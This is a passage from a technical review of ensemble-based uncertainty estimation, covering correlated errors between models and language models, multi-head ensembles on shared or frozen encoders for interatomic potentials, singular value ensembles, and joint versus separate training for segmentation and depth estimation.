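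A second common factor is the starting weights. Developers now usually build a specialist by fine-tuning a pretrained network, so two specialists that share no parameters in use may have begun as identical copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that language models gave to multiple-choice questions. One pair was a text-only Llama model and a vision-language model probably built on a close relative of it. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

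Common ancestry explains only part of the correlation between models' errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within the same family and 0.53 between families. By one measure of how many separate directions the errors vary in, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

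Shortcuts are a third factor, and their effect is less straightforward. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably when the model is used, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) reports a case where shortcuts greatly increased disagreement between networks. We might have expected the opposite, because shortcuts are often the simplest way to fit the data, so separate networks could learn the same one and make the same mistakes.

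In one experiment, researchers trained ensembles of three separate networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In one version of the data, the colour of the whole image revealed the class. In another, a small coloured patch did, and a third version had no such shortcut. They then tested the networks on zeros, which belong to none of the classes. Without a shortcut, the networks varied in confidence and agreement, and disagreed completely on only a few zeros. With a strong colour shortcut, they gave confident but conflicting answers to most zeros. In the entropy decomposition, epistemic uncertainty was close to its maximum and aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero.

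A plausible explanation is that a network relying on colour has little information to use when the colour doesn't indicate a class, so each network's prediction is arbitrary. If a zero had the colour of the first class, all three networks would presumably predict that class with confidence. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts don't necessarily cause disagreement if all the networks learn the same mapping. An operator can therefore use disagreement to detect that a familiar cue is missing, but this is likely to fail when the cue is present and misleading.

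### Disagreement shrinks with training and size

Networks that disagree at first may come to agree with more training. The collapse that Gillis and colleagues saw after long training occurred in heads on one network body, so we can't infer from it what separate networks would do. Wimmer and colleagues trained three separate networks and saw a similar effect in one case, when the coloured patch was in every training image. The networks then started to agree again later in training.

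Gillis and colleagues propose a way to detect the loss. They multiply the members' probabilities for a class by

$$\Gamma_k = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{k\sigma}\right)$$

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here $\mu$ is the members' average probability for the class, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between members, and $k$ is a sensitivity that the operator chooses. If $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.26. If $\sigma$ is only 0.001, the factor stays at 1 for both values. When changing $k$ no longer affects the uncertainty estimates, the members have become nearly identical. An operator could also just monitor $\sigma$, which would reveal the same problem.

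Larger networks also tend to disagree less. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits, using wider networks each time. The table gives the mutual information, the epistemic part of the uncertainty, on new digits and on pictures of clothing. The last column gives the AUROC for using mutual information to tell clothing from digits.

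| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The widest networks disagreed about half as much on clothing as the narrowest, although neither had been trained on clothing. Ranking inputs by disagreement still separated clothing from digits at least as well, because disagreement on digits fell even faster. The main risk here is therefore that an operator sets an alarm threshold on small networks and keeps it for large ones. However, Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found that the ranking deteriorated significantly for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

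Kirsch proposes that a wide network acts like an ensemble of smaller networks and averages away their differences before it produces an output. To demonstrate the effect of averaging with real ensembles, he trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups, and treated each group's average as one ensemble member. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, they disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became a slightly worse way to identify those photographs as unfamiliar. This is expected, because averaging reduces the networks' individual errors. The 24 networks still disagree, but mostly within the groups, and comparing the groups' averages doesn't measure that disagreement.

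If wide networks contain such hidden ensembles, it should be possible to extract them. Kirsch learned ten masks for a single wide network, each keeping a different subset of its weights. The ten resulting subnetworks had a mutual information of 0.086 on clothing, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width. The result fits his explanation but, as he says, doesn't prove it. It also suggests that some of the variety people get from replicates is available inside one model.

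For these wide networks, the replicates added little. The entropy of a single network's probabilities distinguished clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.852 for the entropy of the ten networks' averaged probabilities.

### Correlated errors between language models

Language models allow a much larger test of independence, because many organisations train them separately and test them on the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 349 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, which covered 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

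Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only slightly more independent. Among the 71 models, having the same developer raised the agreement between wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised that agreement by more than 5 points. The best models, which an operator would most want to combine, therefore tend to be the least independent. Some of the accuracy effect may be due to mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models.

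Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors are not especially correlated. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the models disagreed on many of the questions the vote got wrong, and that disagreement could have served as a warning.

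Complete agreement on a wrong answer is rare in large groups. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one question, and 36 chose the same wrong option on six more. An operator who asked all 37 models would have seen some disagreement on the other 159.

For numerical answers, the correlation between errors shows how much another model is worth. Suppose $N$ members have the same error variance and each pair has the error correlation $\rho$. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

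$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent members. In terms of the shared and private errors described earlier, a split that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also uses for language models, $\rho$ is the shared fraction of a member's error variance. The spread between members reflects only the remaining fraction, $1-\rho$.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured these correlations for 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured them for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecasting 568 events, and cites typical values for human forecasters. Applying the formula to the correlations reported in both papers gives the last two columns below.

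| Members | Error correlation | Equivalent independent members | Error variance visible in the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | 0.906 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 30 answers from different small models | 0.591 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 3 large models forecasting events | 0.771 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 3 human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.5 to 1.9 | 90% to 70% |

The forecasting figure should be read with caution, because unforeseeable outcomes add to every forecaster's error. Even so, the table suggests that averaging does little to improve accuracy, since averaging thirty answers from different small models reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. The different models look more useful as a source of warnings, because their spread reflects 41% of the error variance, more than four times as much as the spread of repeated answers from one model.

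### Errors that one model repeats and others do not

A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement with other models can reveal these errors.

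Their method only needs the text of the answers. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the answers of the model under test, and let $r^{(i)}_1,\dots,r^{(i)}_n$ be the answers of model $i$ in a comparison group of $m$ models. A function $s$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning. The three uncertainties are

$$\mathrm{AU}=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j}s(r_k,r_j),\qquad \mathrm{TU}=1-\frac{1}{mn^2}\sum_{i,k,j}s\bigl(r_k,r^{(i)}_j\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\mathrm{TU}-\mathrm{AU}.$$

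AU, the aleatoric part, is how much the model's answers differ from each other. TU, the total, is how much they differ from the group's answers. EU, the epistemic part, is TU minus AU. Suppose a model repeats one answer exactly, and its average similarity to the group's answers is 0.3. Then AU is 0, and both TU and EU are 0.7. If the model's answers have an average similarity of 0.5 both to each other and to the group's, AU and TU are 0.5 and EU is 0. The name "aleatoric" is not quite accurate, because a model's answers can also vary when the question is clear but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

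Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on ten tasks. Seven were question-answering tasks, and the other three were school mathematics, translation from German and summarisation. For a fair comparison, they computed TU from ten answers, two from each of the five models, and AU from ten answers from one model.

Averaged over the five models, TU distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than AU did on every task. Its AUROC was higher by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, by 0.14 on conversational questions and by 0.13 on translation. TU also did better on larger models. On short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for AU, and 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.53.

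The most relevant test used only the 5% of cases with the lowest AU, where the model under test was most consistent. Wrong answers still had significantly higher EU than right ones. This counts against earlier proposals to consult other models only when the first one shows high uncertainty, because that rule would miss these errors. The second model doesn't have to be better, since one less than half the size of the Mistral model under test still improved the AUROC, though larger ones helped more on trivia questions.

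Disagreement between models (EU) is useful here as a supplement to AU, but it is a poor replacement for it. Hamidieh and colleagues ranked answers by each measure and discarded the most doubtful. Averaged over all possible fractions kept, the remaining answers had more errors with EU alone than with AU alone on seven of the ten tasks. With TU, which combines the two, they had fewer errors than with AU on all ten. The gains were less consistent at a fixed cut-off. When the most doubtful fifth was discarded, 69.2% of the remaining HotpotQA answers were correct with TU and 66.2% with AU, but on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 73.0% were correct with TU and 75.0% with AU.

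EU worked best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right. On such tasks, they tend to agree on correct answers and give different answers when they are wrong. It worked worst on summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable and disagreement is a poor indicator of error. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that EU will be too low if the models have similar training data or biases.

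The evaluation may hide some of those cases. Another Llama model judged which answers were correct, and Kim and colleagues found that such judges mark wrong answers as right when they would make the same mistake. Where this happened, errors common to all the models counted as correct answers with low uncertainty, which would make the method look better than it is. Still, the improvement over AU is broad enough that the judge alone is unlikely to explain it.

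### Comparing the confidence of different specialists

When two specialist models give conflicting outputs, a program has to decide which one to use. If the segmentation network labels a pixel "sky" with confidence 0.8 and the depth network puts it 6 metres away with confidence 0.9, choosing the depth network for its higher confidence only makes sense if the two confidences are comparable.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, studied this problem in classifiers with several branches. Each branch receives a different set of features of the same object and reports its own uncertainty, and a common approach gives more weight to the branches that report less. For $K$ classes, a branch assigns a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ to each class, from which it computes the class probabilities $p_k$ and its uncertainty $u$:

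$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1).$$

With two classes, a branch that assigns evidence of 4 and 1 has an uncertainty of 0.29. A branch that assigns 40 and 10 favours the first class in the same proportion, but its uncertainty is only 0.04, so it would dominate the decision. Training rewards each branch for putting more evidence on the correct class but doesn't set a common scale across branches. Changing the depth of one branch changed its uncertainty for the same input. On a set of object images, branches with the same uncertainty differed in how often they were right.

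The natural remedy is to calibrate each specialist separately, so that a confidence of 0.9 means 90% accuracy for all of them. Zhang and colleagues tried both this and rescaling each branch's evidence. They compared the two methods with a router, a network that uses the features from all the branches to set each branch's weight for each input. Averaged over six datasets, the router was 0.91 percentage points more accurate than the best method based on the branches' own uncertainties, and it was better calibrated. The gain is modest, so separate calibration may be good enough for some uses.

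Calibrating each specialist separately is not always enough, because calibration measures average reliability, and a specialist's reliability on one input may depend on information that only another specialist's input contains. For example, a camera image may show heavy rain, which makes a laser scanner's distances less reliable than the scanner's own confidence suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that in such cases any rule based only on the specialists' separate outputs must do worse than the best possible weighting.

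The router did not fix calibration either. Its average ECE across eight datasets was 18.2%, compared with 26.5% for the next best method. On the PIE dataset, it was right 97.9% of the time but had an ECE of 52.5%, so its average confidence was below 50%. The router also makes the specialists less separate, since a router error can affect the weight of every branch at once.

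## Several output heads on one shared encoder

Instead of training an ensemble of separate networks, researchers can use less compute by training one encoder with several heads that all perform the same task. Interatomic potentials are a good test of this design. These networks take the positions and elements of the atoms in a structure and predict its energy and the force on each atom. Researchers can check the predictions against density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, so "error" below means the difference from DFT.

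Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, named this design a shallow ensemble. They wanted a method that adds little computation and is easy to attach to an existing network. The heads also provide an uncertainty for later calculations, such as estimating a melting point from predicted forces. A researcher can run the calculation once per head and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

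### How to build the ensemble

Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, built their ensembles with MACE, a widely used design for interatomic potentials. Its encoder computes a list of numbers $h_i$ that describes the surroundings of atom $i$. Each head $n$ converts this description into the atom's contribution to the energy, and the force follows from how the total energy changes when the atom moves. Leaving out some constants and the sum over network layers, the predictions of head $n$ are

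$$E_n=\sum_i R_n(h_i),\qquad \mathbf F_{i,n}=-\frac{\partial E_n}{\partial \mathbf r_i},$$

where $R_n$ is the function computed by the head and $\mathbf r_i$ is the atom's position. The ensemble's prediction is the mean over its $N$ heads. Its uncertainty for an atom is the standard deviation between heads, averaged over the three directions of the force:

$$\sigma_i=\frac13\sum_{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(F^{(\alpha)}_{i,n}-\bar F^{(\alpha)}_i\bigr)^2}.$$

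Heads with the same starting weights and the same training data would stay identical. Random starting weights are one way to make them differ. Beck and colleagues also train the heads on different data, using one of two schemes. The disjoint scheme divides the training structures evenly among eight heads, so each gets 12.5%. The overlapping scheme gives each head its own random 80%. Each structure trains only the heads it is assigned to, but all the structures train the encoder.

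The last step is to multiply the spread by a constant $\alpha$, which corrects for shared error on average. Beck and colleagues calculate it from validation data with known errors $\Delta y_i$:

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{N_{\text{val}}}\sum_i\frac{(\Delta y_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

This formula averages the ratio of squared error to squared spread over atoms, so a few atoms where the heads agree on a wrong answer can inflate $\alpha$. Suppose the ratio is 4 for 99 atoms and 10,000 for the hundredth. Then $\alpha$ is about 10, although 2 would be right for the other 99.

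Another option is to train the spread itself. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) attaches 16, 32 or 64 heads with different random starts to a pretrained model and uses the Gaussian negative log-likelihood as the training loss. For a prediction $\bar y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, this loss is, up to a constant,

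$$\frac{(y-\bar y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\sigma^2.$$

For a given error, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the error's size. If $\sigma$ is the spread of the heads, training therefore pushes them apart on structures where their mean is wrong. This could make the spread reflect some of the shared error, at least on data like the training set. The method still includes a calibration step afterwards.

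Predicting energies with the ensemble takes little compute, because a single pass through the network gives the predictions of all the heads. The mean force takes no more compute than with a normal model. The spread of the forces takes more, because the program has to calculate the derivative for each head separately.

### Heads and separate networks on small systems

Beck and colleagues first tested the design on 3BPA, a flexible drug-like molecule. They trained on structures from simulations at 300 K and tested on structures from 1200 K, where the molecule bends and twists into a wider range of shapes. They compared disjoint heads, overlapping heads and a committee of separate MACE networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.

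For forces, the heads did almost as well as the separate networks. After rescaling, the average error rose in line with the spread in all three ensembles, and no atom had a large force error with a small spread. Some atoms had a large spread and a small error, which is less of a problem because a model can be right by luck.

The ensembles differed mainly in how much rescaling they needed. The separate networks had the lowest scaling factor, followed by the disjoint heads and then the overlapping heads, which needed a significantly higher factor in every system tested. We would expect this order if sharing an encoder and sharing training data both turn private error into shared error. The similar results after rescaling suggest that the private error was roughly proportional to the total error on this molecule, as a single scaling factor requires.

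In all three ensembles, the relation between spread and error was much weaker for energies than for forces, and the ensembles were overconfident on structures with large energy errors. At 300 K, the correlation between energy spread and energy error was close to zero. The separate networks had the same problem, so the shared encoder isn't the main cause.

The separate networks also made more accurate predictions, but they had almost eight times as many trainable parameters. Averaging their predictions reduced the error. Averaging the overlapping heads made little difference, as expected when most of the error is shared, but it did help the disjoint heads, especially with small training sets, where each head had seen very few structures.

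Two further tests gave similar results. For liquid water, Beck and colleagues trained on 111 structures and tested on simulations that treat the atomic nuclei as quantum particles. The training data included no simulations of this kind, and errors rose sharply for both kinds of ensemble. The heads' spread correlated more strongly with the error than the separate networks' spread did, but the heads also made more large errors. For ten small organic molecules, the separate networks' spread correlated best with the force error and the overlapping heads' spread worst. For energy errors, the correlation was 0.37 for the separate networks and the disjoint heads, and 0.29 for the overlapping heads.

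Matching separate networks is useful only if their disagreement reliably indicates error, and it doesn't always. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) tested four separately trained networks on 3.76 million molecules. The rank correlation between the networks' spread and the actual error was only 0.229. Flagging the half of the molecules with the larger spread correctly classified 57.6% of all molecules as above or below an error limit, compared with the 50% expected from flagging a random half. The paper attributes the weak performance to the networks' shared training data, in which some kinds of molecules are rare.

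### Adding heads to a frozen foundation model

The case for sharing an encoder is strongest when training another one would take a lot of compute. MACE-MP-0b is a foundation model for materials, meaning that it was trained on a broad dataset so that others could use it for many purposes. Training took 2,600 GPU hours on about 146,000 crystal structures. Beck and colleagues froze its encoder, attached eight heads with random starting weights, and trained only the heads.

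Beck and colleagues also used the heads' disagreement to choose a smaller training set. In each round, they had the heads predict the forces in the available structures, added the 100 structures with the largest disagreement to the training set, and retrained the heads. They stopped at 8,000 structures, about 5% of the original set, and gave each head 1,000 of them. The new heads added about 15,000 parameters, less than 0.2% of the model, and their final training took 37 hours on one newer GPU.

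The new heads were only slightly less accurate than the original model on structures from OMat24, a large collection that neither was trained on. Choosing the data by disagreement helped only a little, since 8,000 randomly chosen structures gave similar results. Reducing the set further to 1,000 structures clearly increased the errors.

The spread still correlated well with the force error, although less well than in the models trained from scratch for one system. Unlike in the 3BPA test, large errors occasionally came with a small spread. Beck and colleagues calculated these correlations after excluding forces on which the original model was off by more than 5 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström) and energies on which it was off by more than 1 eV. The excluded values were only 0.019% of the OMat24 test values, and a few extreme errors would otherwise have dominated the results. But an operator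 would most want a warning about these cases, and the correlations don't show whether the heads disagreed on them.

An alternative is to fine-tune eight complete copies of the foundation model, so that each has its own encoder. Beck and colleagues tried this with the same 8,000 structures, again split evenly, and the same total computation. The correlation between spread and error was adequate, but the prediction error was roughly four times that of the original model. Each copy had adjusted its whole encoder using only 1,000 structures, which probably damaged what the encoder had learned from the full dataset. Frozen encoders are therefore better when data and computation are limited. Beck and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on more data would reduce the errors but require more computation.

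### An ensemble of differently designed potentials

*Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid the computation needed for training. Research groups and companies have already published more than twenty foundation models for materials, with different designs. Liu and colleagues run several of them on the same structure and measure how much their predicted forces differ.

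For each model $k$, they find the atom $j$ on which its force $\mathbf F_{j,k}$ is furthest from the models' average force $\langle\mathbf F_j\rangle$. The uncertainty of the structure combines these largest differences:

$$U=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\Bigl[\max_j\bigl\|\mathbf F_{j,k}-\langle\mathbf F_j\rangle\bigr\|\Bigr]^2},\qquad w_k=\frac{1/\mathrm{RMSE}_k}{\sum_{k'}1/\mathrm{RMSE}_{k'}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{RMSE}_k$ is the model's root-mean-square force error on the OMat24 test set, so more accurate models get more weight. For example, three models with errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 eV/Å get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If their largest differences from the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 eV/Å, $U$ is 0.26 eV/Å. With equal weights, $U$ would be 0.29 eV/Å.

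Liu and colleagues ranked 18 models by accuracy, started the ensemble with the best five and added the others one at a time. With equal weights, the rank correlation between $U$ and the true force error peaked at 0.82 with six models, and adding less accurate ones lowered it. With the weights above, it reached 0.87 with eleven models, which became the final ensemble. They used the same test set to set the weights, choose the number of models and evaluate the result, so 0.87 may be slightly optimistic. But $U$ also worked on about 378,000 structures from other datasets, with correlations of 0.92 for metals and alloys, 0.88 for inorganic compounds and 0.82 for other materials.

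$U$ was also close in size to the actual error, without any rescaling. Liu and colleagues suggest trusting the predictions for structures with $U$ below 1 eV/Å. On most datasets, the root-mean-square force error for these structures was about 0.1 eV/Å or less. For one alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, discarding fewer than 5% of the structures reduced this error from 10 to below 0.1 eV/Å.

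They compared $U$ with the confidence output of a single model, Orb. Both had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the error, but structures with the same Orb confidence could have errors that differed by a factor of up to 100, and some with moderate confidence had errors above 10 eV/Å. Keeping the 80% of structures with the lowest $U$ gave a force error below 0.06 eV/Å, while selecting by Orb's confidence reached this accuracy only when about 40% were kept. Part of this gap may come from the force predictions, since the result for $U$ uses the mean of eleven models and the result for Orb uses Orb alone.

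Neither Liu and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues tested the two approaches on the same structures. Both groups used data from OMat24, but their correlations are not comparable because Beck and colleagues used a different correlation coefficient, measured errors for individual atoms rather than whole structures, and excluded the largest errors. We therefore can't tell from these results how much better eleven separate models are than eight heads, or whether the difference is worth running eleven models.

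Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that less varied ensembles are overconfident. In one study, shallow ensembles built on MACE detected some unfamiliar structures but systematically underestimated the errors. The same was true of MatterSim's ensemble of five complete networks, which had the same design but different random starts. This suggests that separate encoders are not enough and that different designs and training data also matter.

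### Sharing most of the weights inside the encoder

Between a single frozen encoder and several separate ones, there are designs in which each ensemble member slightly modifies a common encoder. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, use a standard way of splitting a weight matrix $W$ into three parts:

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

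The columns of $V$ are directions in the layer's input, the columns of $U$ are the corresponding directions in its output, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the connection between each pair. All members use the same pretrained $U$ and $V$, but each learns its own $\Sigma$. For two pairs of directions, one member might learn strengths of 3.1 and 0.9, and another 2.8 and 1.2. Each member also has its own bias terms and head.

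With eight members, this Singular Value Ensemble (SVE) added 1% to the parameters of a language model, while eight separate networks would add 700%. Each member still needs its own pass through the network, so SVE does not save computation at inference.

Turkoglu and colleagues compared four SVE members with four fully fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then tested both on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The table gives the results of a single run, with disagreement measured by mutual information.

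| | Separate networks | SVE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| Mutual information, CIFAR-100 | 0.110 | 0.007 |
| Mutual information, CIFAR-10 | 0.354 | 0.026 |
| AUROC for telling the two sets apart | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Accuracy after discarding the 20% with the most disagreement | 92.4% | 92.6% |

The SVE members disagreed only about a fifteenth as much as the separate networks, but their disagreement ranked images equally well. In the 3BPA test, too, sharing weights made the spread much smaller but no less informative. For both ensembles, the confidence of the averaged prediction was better than disagreement at finding errors on CIFAR-100. Discarding the least confident 20% of predictions left accuracy at 94.2% for the separate networks and 94.4% for SVE.

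Making the members disagree more does not necessarily help. SVE members start from slightly different strengths, usually about 1% away from the pretrained values. In a test on flower photographs, this gave 94.8% accuracy and a mutual information (a measure of disagreement) of 0.039. Starting them 10% away increased the mutual information to 0.106 but reduced accuracy to 76.3%. With no initial difference, the members stayed identical and the mutual information was zero.

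SVE also depends on a good pretrained encoder. It did better than the separate networks on CIFAR-100 when the encoder had been pretrained on a large image collection, but it did worst of all the methods when the encoder's weights were random.

The comparison also includes an earlier result for an ensemble that varied only the last layer of a language model, Llama-2-7B. It answered 72.0% of school science questions correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single fine-tuned model and 85.8% for SVE. Beck and colleagues lost much less accuracy with their frozen encoder. One likely reason is that their MACE encoder had already learned to predict forces, the same task as the new heads, whereas Llama had learned to predict general text. Adding heads to a frozen encoder is therefore riskier when the new task differs from the encoder's original task.

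### Random starting weights in the heads

Heads on a pretrained encoder can differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data or the data itself. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested which of these differences produces useful disagreement on unfamiliar data.

Researchers have used disagreement between models to estimate accuracy without labels. For many kinds of distribution shift, if the accuracy percentages are put through a standard transformation and each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data is plotted against its accuracy on familiar data, the points lie close to a straight line. In suitable ensembles, the rates at which pairs of models agree on the two kinds of data follow the same line. For example, if pairs that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 70% of unfamiliar ones, a model with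 90% accuracy on the familiar images should have about 70% on the unfamiliar ones.

The table gives the average error of these estimates as a percentage of the true score. Saxena and colleagues trained only a linear head on a frozen encoder for the image test, but fine-tuned whole language models for the text tests.

| What differed between the models | Corrupted images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
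|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start of the head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Training data (a random 10% each) | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Random initialization gave the best accuracy estimates in every test, with the largest advantage when the encoder was frozen. When only the data or its order differed, the models agreed too often on unfamiliar inputs, so the method would overestimate their accuracy there. Jiang and colleagues instead found that networks disagreed most when their training data differed, but they trained the networks from scratch and compared them on familiar images.

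A simple example suggests why random starts matter. Suppose a frozen encoder outputs two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a linear head computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. If $x_2$ is zero for every training input, ordinary training never changes $w_2$. Heads with different random starts therefore keep different values of $w_2$ and disagree on inputs with a large $x_2$. If the heads had all started with the same weights, they would share one value of $w_2$ whatever data each was trained on, and $x_2$ couldn't make them disagree. Real features are rarely exactly zero, but short training may leave many of the weights close to their starting values.

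These results concern accuracy on a whole dataset, so they don't show that random starts are best for flagging individual errors. The method also fails when accuracy on familiar data is unrelated to accuracy on unfamiliar data, as it was for medical images from different laboratories. In that case, the agreement rates did not follow a line either, so an operator could tell not to use the estimate.

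### Errors in the frozen encoder

In the two-feature example, the heads disagree only because the encoder gives the unfamiliar input an unusual value of $x_2$. If the encoder produced the same activations for it as for a familiar input, the spread would be equally small for both, and neither random starts nor more heads would help.

Beck and colleagues found similar errors when they left one molecule out of the training data and tested on it. The rescaled spread was too small for most atoms. For uracil, the worst cases were the carbon atoms in its ring. The training data contained many other carbon rings, but uracil was the only molecule in the set with nitrogen atoms in a ring. Beck and colleagues think the ensemble members made similar, wrong predictions because the carbon atoms' surroundings resembled those in the training data. They draw this conclusion about ensembles in general, so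 we can't attribute the failure to the shared encoder alone.

The heads can also share errors that don't come from the encoder. With the frozen foundation model, large errors with a small spread were most noticeable on structures from the original training set that the new heads had not seen. The original head used the same encoder and was considerably more accurate on these structures, so the encoder's output must have contained the information for better predictions, but the eight new heads sometimes all failed to use it.

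None of these experiments measures how much of the hidden error comes from the encoder. The eight fine-tuned copies of MACE-MP-0b all started from the same pretrained encoder, so they could have inherited the same mistakes. The separate networks in the SVE experiments appear to have the same limitation, and Turkoglu and colleagues warn that SVE can inherit biases and misleading correlations from its pretrained encoder. A better test would attach several heads to each of several independently trained encoders, then compare how much predictions vary within each encoder and between encoders on structures with large errors. The models Liu and colleagues used could supply the encoders.

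## Joint and separate training compared on the same tasks

In the experiments with several heads on one encoder, every head performed the same task. Landgraf and colleagues tested joint training more directly by comparing their two specialists, SegFormer for labels and DepthFormer for distances, with SegDepthFormer, which performs both tasks. The joint model was slightly less accurate at labelling street scenes but much better at indicating which labels were wrong.

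### How the comparison works

Landgraf and colleagues used two datasets that provide both labels and distances. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images and 500 test images of streets, and NYUv2 has 795 training images and 654 test images of rooms. All three models have the same type of encoder and train for the same number of passes through the data. The joint model's training loss is the sum of the two specialists' losses.

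They tested each model in four versions:

- a single network
- a single network run ten times with random activations switched off (dropout sampling)
- ten heads per task on one encoder
- ten complete networks

For labels, the uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. For distances, it is the networks' average predicted variance plus the variance between their estimates. Both measure total uncertainty, so disagreement between the networks is only part of what the comparison tests.

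A pixel counts as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the average for its image. A predicted label is accurate if it is the correct class, and a predicted distance is accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one, which is between 16 and 25 metres for a surface 20 metres away. The main score, $p(\text{uncertain}\mid\text{inaccurate})$, is the share of inaccurate pixels that count as uncertain, so a score of 0.4 means that 60% of inaccurate pixels are not identified as uncertain.

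### A large gain on one task and one dataset

The table gives this score for separate training, followed by the score for joint training.

| | Street labels | Room labels | Street distances | Room distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.395 → 0.592 | 0.651 → 0.659 | 0.476 → 0.472 | 0.449 → 0.446 |
| Dropout sampling (20%) | 0.424 → 0.592 | 0.706 → 0.710 | 0.555 → 0.523 | 0.478 → 0.450 |
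| Ten heads, one encoder | 0.456 → 0.696 | 0.681 → 0.692 | 0.467 → 0.463 | 0.423 → 0.403 |
| Ten networks | 0.416 → 0.609 | 0.675 → 0.682 | 0.486 → 0.493 | 0.475 → 0.453 |

For street labels, ten specialist networks flagged 41.6% of the errors and took 668 milliseconds per image, while a single joint network flagged 59.2% in 22 milliseconds and also estimated the distances. Because there was only one joint network, its gain can't come from disagreement between replicates.

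Ten heads per task on one shared encoder gave the best result, flagging 69.6% of the labelling errors, while ten complete joint networks flagged 60.9%. This counts against the idea that separate encoders always give better warnings, although the two designs also differ in training. Each batch of images trains only one of the ten heads per task, so each head gets about a tenth as many updates as a complete network would.

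Joint training made the predicted labels slightly less accurate. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true regions by the number in at least one of them, then averages over the classes. On street scenes, mIoU fell from 0.772 with separate training to 0.738 with joint training for one network, and from 0.784 to 0.755 for ten.

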